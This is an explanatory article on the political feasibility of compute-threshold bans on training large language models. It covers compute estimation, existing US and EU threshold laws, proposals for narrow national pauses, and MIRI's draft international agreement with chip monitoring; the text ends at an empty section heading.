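# Political feasibility of compute-threshold moratoria on training large language models

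## What a compute-threshold moratorium is

A compute-threshold moratorium is a legal ban on training artificial intelligence models with more than a set amount of computation. It would last for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. The usual targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. No government has adopted such a ban, but several have laws that use compute thresholds for milder purposes, and most arguments about a moratorium start from those laws.

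### Training, chips and clusters

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The numbers begin as random values. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the computer reads a passage, predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In a second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. Models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants in this second stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a note by Anthropic's chief science officer.

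Inference is running a finished model to produce answers. A ban on training does not restrict it, so every model that exists when the ban begins can stay in use and on sale.

Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying and adding. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. It is easy to confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure that appears in most American laws on the subject.

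Developers therefore wire many thousands of chips together into clusters. The research institute Epoch AI lists one at New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It cost about $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The H100, a later Nvidia chip now commonly used for such comparisons, performs around 10^15 operations a second. If the whole site were used to train a single model at 40% of its rated speed, a plausible figure for a real training run, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about four days.

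### Estimating training compute

A short formula gives a good estimate for pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

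Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That was a very large run for its time but is no longer close to the largest. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which charts Epoch AI's figures, counts operations the same way. Its highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which is about 25 times the Llama figure. Growth of this size is normal. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models increases about fivefold a year, so it matters how long a fixed threshold would continue to single out the largest runs.

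The Llama figure is more reliable than the one for GPT-6 Astra, because Meta published both inputs and anyone can check the result. OpenAI has published neither input, so Epoch AI had to estimate. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. This lack of information became apparent on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier of capability. McCandlish thought outsiders had generally overestimated the company's use of computation, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning.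 A commenter in the same thread pointed out that McCandlish's claim covers only "most" of the models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more.

To apply the formula, a regulator would therefore need the developer's own records or an independent way to see which chips ran and for how long. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, so any statute has to specify which operations count.

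### What a moratorium is not

The mildest rule a government can attach to a compute threshold is a reporting duty, which lets a company train a model of any size if it gives the authorities or the public certain information about it. A licence goes further, because the company needs permission before it starts and officials can refuse. A moratorium prohibits all training above the threshold until a set date or until a stated condition is met, and companies cannot apply for permission. In practice, a licence and a moratorium can have similar effects. A licence works as a ban if nobody can pass its safety test, and a ban works much like a licence if it lifts for any developer who meets a stated safety condition.

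A ban can also specify a capability instead of an amount of compute. It might forbid models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, or models that can carry out AI research unaided. Such a rule targets the capabilities people fear, which training compute tracks only loosely. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can calculate the compute a training run will use before it starts. For this reason, Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter but recommend them for later decisions.

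A third possible yardstick, between computation and capability, is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each laboratory adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross a limit only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss figures and a list of drawbacks. Loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Pachocki's proposal is voluntary and would slow frontier development in steps, so it is a pace limit rather than a moratorium.

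A halt to building data centres also differs from a training moratorium because it restricts the hardware rather than its use. Owners of existing clusters could still train whatever their chips allowed, while companies that only wanted more capacity for inference would have to stop building. Under a training moratorium, construction continues, so the amount of hardware that could be used to break the ban keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year. A government worried about a rush of giant training runs when a moratorium ended would have to consider both measures.

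### The open letter of 2023

The idea became widely known in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

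An inspector cannot measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. The threshold was still vague because OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, which outside estimates put at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates doubted that asking one particular group to pause would solve anything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite halt.

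No laboratory paused after the letter. Sixteen months later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, trained with nearly twice the estimated compute of GPT-4, and put its weights online for anyone to download. But the letter brought the risks of large training runs into ordinary politics, and within a year and a half both the United States and the European Union had rules that depended on the size of a training run.

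### Thresholds in law

In the United States, the first such rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies developing a model that would take more than 10^26 operations to train had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Heim and Koessler note that the order separately required owners of clusters above a certain speed to report them, whatever they used them for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so by that estimate no model released while the order was in force had passed the threshold.

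The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of the American one. Under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer may try to rebut this presumption. Otherwise, it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the European threshold but well under the American one. China has no such law, although Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI statute that used training compute as one criterion for "critical AI".

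California came closer to a prohibition with SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further for some purpose) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training began and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have banned the release, but not the training, of covered models that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. The ban therefore depended on a judgement about risk, and compute was used only to define which models were subject to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting among other things that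 a rule for the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the prohibition. The compute count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The legislature seems to have known that the threshold might be too high. Its findings, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), warn that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may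 one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and described 10^26 as a starting point, has since June 2026 recommended 10^25 for large developers, IT之家 reports.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the earlier text with disclosure duties. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The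 heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The RAISE Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence, but a company meets the requirement by filing its name, addresses, owners and contact persons and paying its share of the regulator's costs, whatever the size of its next training run. The transparency report does not restrict training either, because it is due when a developer releases a model, after training has ended.

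All of these measures attach duties to large training runs, and none forbids one. That fits the recommendations of Heim and Koessler, who wrote the main academic defence of compute thresholds. They think training compute is the best metric available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it is easy to calculate, known in advance, hard to reduce without weakening the model, and open to checks by outsiders such as cloud providers. But they call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they argue that compute alone should generally not determine what a developer has to do. A moratorium would use compute alone to decide which training runs to forbid. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures based on compute if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. A temporary ban might qualify, but only if the conditions for lifting it could be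 met.

### Political feasibility

People who disagree about whether a moratorium is politically feasible are often answering different questions. The four that matter are whether anyone has the legal power to impose the ban, whether a majority would vote for it, whether others could detect a violation, and whether rivals would also hold back.

The disclosure laws passed with little doubt about legal power, so the issue is easy to overlook, but ordering a company not to use its own chips is a much greater intrusion than ordering it to publish a document. The source of the power also affects how long a rule lasts. One president's order lasted less than fifteen months before the next president revoked it. State laws are vulnerable to federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President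 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An act of Congress would be more secure, and members introduced bills in 2026 that go well beyond disclosure.

A majority in this sense includes everyone whose consent the law needs. SB 1047 passed both houses of the California legislature, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a prohibition, but negotiations with the governor reduced it to reporting duties. Two cases are not many, but in both, lawmakers kept the threshold after dropping the ban that the legislature had tied to it. A moratorium also has to keep its majority for as long as it lasts, through elections and despite whatever the pause costs companies and their investors.

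Violations would also be harder to detect under a moratorium. Today's laws rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. This may be tolerable while exceeding the threshold only triggers paperwork, because a company gains little by understating its compute. Under a ban, a developer with an idle $35 billion cluster would have a strong reason to split a run into parts, relabel it or move it abroad, and a $3 million fine would not deter it. Enforcement would require much larger penalties and inspectors who could tell from the outside that a forbidden run was under way.

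Gates raised the last question, about rivals, when he objected to the open letter. A company that stops while its competitors continue loses ground to them, and a country may fear the same. A law can bind all the competitors within one country, but no authority can do so across borders. Each government therefore has to judge whether the others will stop, which depends on whether violations can be detected. A legislator who doubts that anyone could detect a secret Chinese training run has a good reason to vote against an American ban.

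## The case for a narrow rule on the few largest developers

A narrow rule is a moratorium with a threshold so high that only a handful of developers can reach it. The case for one is mostly practical. If a ban binds five companies, the regulator knows whom to inspect, the companies have a lot to lose by cheating, and hardly anyone else has a reason to object. These advantages depend on facts about the industry, some of which support the case more than others.

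### How few developers there are

To finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed. At the price of the New Carlisle site, roughly $50,000 per H100-equivalent (the computing power of one H100), that hardware would cost about $1.6 billion. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredth as much, about 320 H100s or $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

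Few organisations have trained models at the upper end of this range. Epoch AI's latest full count, from mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 FLOP from twelve developers. Later estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra bring the totals to thirteen developers above 10^25 and three above 10^26.

| Country | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
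| United States | 7: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 3: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | 4: Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai | None known |
| France | 1: Mistral | None known |
| Saudi Arabia | 1: Aramco | None known |

The figures are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models may have passed 10^25. Anthropic is in the last column because of a single speculative estimate, for Claude Opus 4. Google may be missing from that column only because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's AI laboratory probably had more computing power than Anthropic or xAI at the end of 2025. A ban at 10^26 would probably apply to three to five companies today, all American.

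The premise that only a few firms own suitable clusters is weaker. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the five developers with the most computing power at less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller laboratories' models and much else, and some of those clusters could handle a 10^26 run. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Renting lets a regulator also check the cloud company's records of what it supplied, but it means that a newcomer with enough money could pass the threshold without building a cluster.

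The number of models above a fixed threshold will also grow. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many would come from the same developers. Epoch also projected that only 11 models in 2030 would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A threshold that rose with the frontier could therefore stay narrow for years, unlike one fixed at 10^26.

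### Known companies with something to lose

Reporting laws already require most of these companies to identify themselves. The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the systemic-risk condition, or once the developer knows that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends (the Commission's *Article 52*). California's definition of a frontier developer also covers anyone who has started to train a model above 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to begin by listing every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and adding up the compute, so a company that obeys the disclosure law will already have made the calculation that a ban would require.

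European officials have begun to use this information. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 developers received one, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险*, 2026).

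Regulating only a few firms also makes closer supervision possible. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories. This would take only a modest number of inspectors for five firms, but no government could staff it for a thousand. Large companies also have revenue to pay fines, executives who can be prosecuted and thousands of employees, any of whom might report a violation.

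However, these laws cover training much less than release, and a moratorium would forbid training runs that happen before any release. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. The article on Huxiu argues that the Act's definition excludes models still in research and development, so a developer testing an unreleased system may have no obligations to the Commission. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may bind a developer that never releases its model to the public. An Illinois law can be triggered by development as well as release, but its main disclosure duties are still due at release, according to Huxiu. A ban on training would need clearer wording than any of these laws.

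Martino Lena has a different complaint, that the AI Office has to work with ideas of "safe" and "frontier" that the companies partly define. This is a smaller problem for a compute threshold, because once a statute says which operations count, a company has much less room to argue about its compute total than about whether its tests were thorough enough.

### Who would have to stop

Whether everyone else can carry on as before depends on where the threshold is set. The following comparison assumes the rule counts compute as California's SB 53 does, adding the compute from later fine-tuning to that of the original training run.

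| | Ban above 10^26 FLOP | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | General pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Sells existing models and trains new ones up to the limit | Sells existing models and runs small experiments | Sells existing models |
| Mid-sized laboratory | Carries on, with room for runs about 25 times larger | Has to cut its runs to about a quarter of their present size | Sells existing models |
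| University group | Carries on | Carries on, unless it has hundreds of top chips | Studies existing models without improving them |
| Firm that fine-tunes open models | Carries on | Can fine-tune small models but not the best open ones | Sells its present product |
| Ordinary user | Keeps every existing model and still gets new ones | Keeps every existing model but sees few better ones | Keeps every existing model |

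The row for mid-sized laboratories is based on recent Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 each took a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and DeepSeek-V3.1 slightly less. Z.ai has passed 10^25 with another model, but these are typical amounts of training compute for a good open model. A rule at 10^24 would forbid all three models, while a rule at 10^26 would not affect them.

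The row on fine-tuning depends most on the details of the law. Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose Cursor started from a Kimi model trained with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a 10^24 ban with California's counting rule, which includes the original model's training, Cursor would be over the limit before it began, and any further training would be illegal. If the law counted only new training, Cursor could add up to 10^24 FLOP of its own. Many other firms are in Cursor's position. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Many Qwen models are small, but the larger ones would be over a 10^24 limit. A low threshold with California's counting rule would therefore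 give many ordinary software firms a reason to object, which a narrow rule is supposed to avoid.

The history of SB 53 suggests that narrower bills are easier to pass. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the bill's backers addressed opponents' concerns by excluding models below the compute threshold and by raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. The bill became law, but the same round of changes also weakened its checks by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The same compromise would not work for a ban, which would need audits far more than a disclosure law does.

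### A pause that leaves companies only their customers

The simplest existing design is the first of four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Instead of limiting the size of each training run, the federal government would order frontier companies to devote all their computing capacity to inference for outside customers. Any chip not serving a customer would have to stand idle. The companies could keep selling their existing models but would have no capacity for pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments. The group describes this as a stopgap until the government can set up one of the other options, which let some training resume.

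The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose such a pause with essentially no further preparation, mainly because the order is simple. Auditors would only have to check that the companies' chips are serving outside customers. They would not have to measure a model's capabilities or judge whether a research project makes models safer or merely stronger, a distinction the group expects regulators to find very difficult. If the penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice. The group would prefer auditors to have the access of a trusted employee, and notes that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had similar access at Anthropic. It thinks American companies are unlikely to tamper physically with equipment in their own data centres, so a domestic pause need not wait for special monitoring hardware.

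If the largest developers are forbidden small training runs as well as large ones, they can't evade the rule by splitting a large run into small ones, as they could under a per-run threshold. The government would still need a list of covered companies, which it could draw up using the tests already in state law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The revenue test would miss a well-funded start-up with nothing yet to sell.

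The AI Futures Project also admits several gaps in its proposal. Companies could stockpile generated data and train on it after the pause. Their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, so the same hardware would do more. Reinforcement learning poses a more awkward problem, because producing the attempts that a model learns from is itself inference. A friendly outside firm could buy the attempts as an ordinary customer, grade them and sell the results back as training data. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data or usage logs. Auditors would have to check those promises too, which makes the order less simple than it looks.

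Safety research that needs a company's chips would also stop. The group would like to exempt it but has no quick way to tell it apart from other research. Some of the group's proposals may need approval from Congress. The group worked out all four options in about a week and presents them as a starting point for discussion.

### Manheim's objection of 2023

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2023 that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, let alone enforce one, which conflicts with the claim that a pause needs little preparation. He also thought that, without some assurance, nobody would believe a single country or company that announced a halt, and that stopping alone would favour the least responsible developers.

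Manheim instead proposed passing laws immediately that would take effect later. From 2025, every country would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 without review by an international regulator that could refuse permission. In the meantime, governments would require developers to register systems larger than GPT-3, hire staff to monitor those systems, and establish what legal powers they already had. The delay would give governments time to create the regulator, and the fixed date would make it harder for them to postpone the work.

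No country passed such a law, and the international regulator does not exist. Registration would also have become a larger job since 2023. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found only two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but more than 40 released in 2023. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324. The European and American laws start at much higher thresholds, so their regulators have far fewer developers to follow.

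Much of the national oversight that Manheim found missing now exists, at least on paper. The EU can demand documents and test models itself, American states require reports from the largest developers, and at least one frontier company has let outside evaluators see its internal systems. The objection that nobody could monitor a pause is now much weaker when the pause covers only a handful of companies under one government. Enforcement is less certain, because no regulator has yet ordered a company to stop a training run and then checked that it did.

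The international half of the plan has barely begun. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such a body could become the reviewer Manheim had in mind, but so far it is only a proposal.

### A small opposition with a great deal at stake

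A rule that affects few people has few opponents, but each of them has more reason to fight it. When a law's costs fall on a handful of companies and its benefits spread over everyone, the companies have the means to organise and the public usually doesn't bother. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Most of that money pays for hardware and data centres that the companies ordered because they expected to have better models to sell.

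Their suppliers would join them. Epoch AI expects the industry's investment in AI hardware and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. A ban on a few companies' training runs would therefore worry chip makers, cloud companies, builders and lenders, all of whom talk to legislators even though the law would not regulate them.

The all-inference pause partly addresses this, because it lets companies keep earning. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so a pause would free roughly half of it for customers. Demand might absorb much of that, since computing power was scarce enough in early 2026 for the hourly price of a chip to rise by about 30%. But if every frontier company offered its research capacity for sale in the same month, prices could fall sharply, and investors who paid for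 the next model would still be unhappy. A pause that binds all the leading American companies at once would at least spare each of them the fear of losing ground to the others. The companies' staff are also not united against it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

### Progress below the threshold

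A more serious weakness of a 10^26 rule is that developers can make much better models while staying under the limit. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and would have been legal. It scored 150 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Grok 4, released a month earlier with more than seven times the compute, scored 147. Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and scored 145. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. If GPT-5 took twice the estimated compute, it would have been over the limit, but Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched Grok 4, would still have been far below it. McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's models supports the same conclusion for 2026.

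According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leading companies put much of their computing power into experiments that show which training methods work best, and commit to a large run only afterwards. Some researchers suspect that Grok 4 did no better than smaller models because xAI lacked improvements its competitors had found this way. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A limit on the size of a run would not restrict most of that research.

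Supporters of a narrow rule could respond by lowering the threshold. Anthropic's recommended figure for large developers, 10^25 operations, would have covered GPT-5, and only thirteen known developers have passed it. Or they could stop counting operations for the covered companies and forbid all their training, as the all-inference pause does. That would halt the experiments along with the large runs, without adding companies to inspect. The argument from few regulated parties favours the second approach, because these companies are still few, rich and well known, and so easy to supervise, when they train small models.

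Neither change would bind laboratories outside the rule. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the USCC report notes that Chinese laboratories stay close to it with far less computing power. The AI Futures Project replies that much of this progress comes from American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation) and use algorithms that American researchers discovered, so a pause by the leading American companies would slow them too. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It therefore expects domestic restrictions to gain at most about a year, after which the United States would have to bring other countries into the restrictions or let its companies speed up again.

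## The case for a worldwide halt at a low threshold

A pause by American companies alone might gain even less time than the year the AI Futures Project expects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that it would gain around six months. They think even a joint American and Chinese halt would gain only a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up. They therefore propose a worldwide halt, in which every country bans training above a low threshold and restricts research that would make the threshold useless.

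The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every kind of thinking, until developers can build it safely. They think that could take decades. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, but the argument for the agreement relies on a weaker claim. Many experts see about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Scher and colleagues think no government should accept that risk. Since one superintelligence anywhere could cause the catastrophe, they want a rule that every developer obeys. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller or more distant will find their terms excessive.

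### What developers could still train

The draft treats the pretraining of a new model differently from further training of a finished one.

| Compute used in the run | Pretraining a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
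| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Banned |

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so the ban would reach far beyond frontier developers. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed that level, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

To get approval, a developer would have to show officials its training code and data and estimate the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be at the site and agree in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list, a rule meant to keep new discoveries out. Officials could examine the model while it trained and stop the run if it showed worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions, even above 10^24, for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

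Everyone could keep using existing models. The coding company Cursor could train Moonshot's Kimi further with up to 10^23 FLOP, but would need approval to go above 10^22. A plain 10^24 ban with California's counting rule would not allow Cursor to train Kimi any further.

### Control of the chips

Inspectors cannot easily see how many operations a training run has used, but they can count chips. The draft would therefore require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

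The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. With the low-precision arithmetic that developers now often use, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. If a hidden cluster of 16 ran at half that speed:

16 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Its owner could therefore get away with a small unapproved run, but a run large enough to be banned would take impractically long.

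Companies would still own their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is once inspectors had access, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Officials would track new AI chips from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

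The timetable looks optimistic. Each country would have 120 days to find and declare every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Yet in an appendix, Scher and colleagues estimate that governments could register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day but would need until the second year to register clusters of 16. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also concludes that as the threshold falls, finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail. A narrow rule largely avoids this problem because the hardware for a 10^26 run is hard to hide.

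### Who would run it

An executive council would govern the agreement. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. Other powerful countries might join later. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, approve training runs and propose new thresholds. In an emergency its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

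The draft developed from *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The earlier text relied more on a central authority to check compliance, while the newer one leaves much of this to the American and Chinese intelligence services, on the assumption that neither government would trust anyone else's findings.

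Under this arrangement, if American intelligence suspected covert development in China after China had agreed to stop, the United States could request an inspection at short notice, but the inspection would need the council's consent, and therefore China's. The American government could still act on its own evidence. The draft lets members respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans and asset freezes, then with cyberattacks or the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, with military strikes on the facilities. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against strikes that met the agreement's conditions.

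A country could leave after a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters. The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it after researchers had spent years solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some people hope that AI could do this research, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call that a gamble, because early systems capable of the work may be untrustworthy, and safer ones may not be capable enough.

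### Why the threshold lies below existing models

MIRI does not think today's leading models are dangerous enough by themselves to justify a halt. It still sets its threshold at 10^24 FLOP, well below the compute used to train them, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or a model that could do AI research unaided. Researchers can predict how a model's pretraining loss will fall as compute increases, but only if data and methods stay the same, and loss is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. MIRI admits that 10^24 is also a gamble, since that much compute might already be enough to train such a system.

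The threshold also needs to be low because the agreement would take time to come into force. MIRI imagined this taking one or two years, while developers continued to find more efficient methods. By a fairly low estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 took.

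The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The great powers accepted limits that obliged them to scrap dozens of warships. The MIRI draft is less demanding in that nobody would have to delete a model.

MIRI concedes that a higher threshold would be easier to enforce, since a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a 10^24 FLOP run on 1,000, but it gave this little weight. It accepts harder enforcement because it fears that a model trained below a higher threshold could be fatal. This is its main difference from supporters of a narrow rule, who accept more progress below the threshold in return for a rule that regulators can enforce.

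### Stopping before a dangerous model exists

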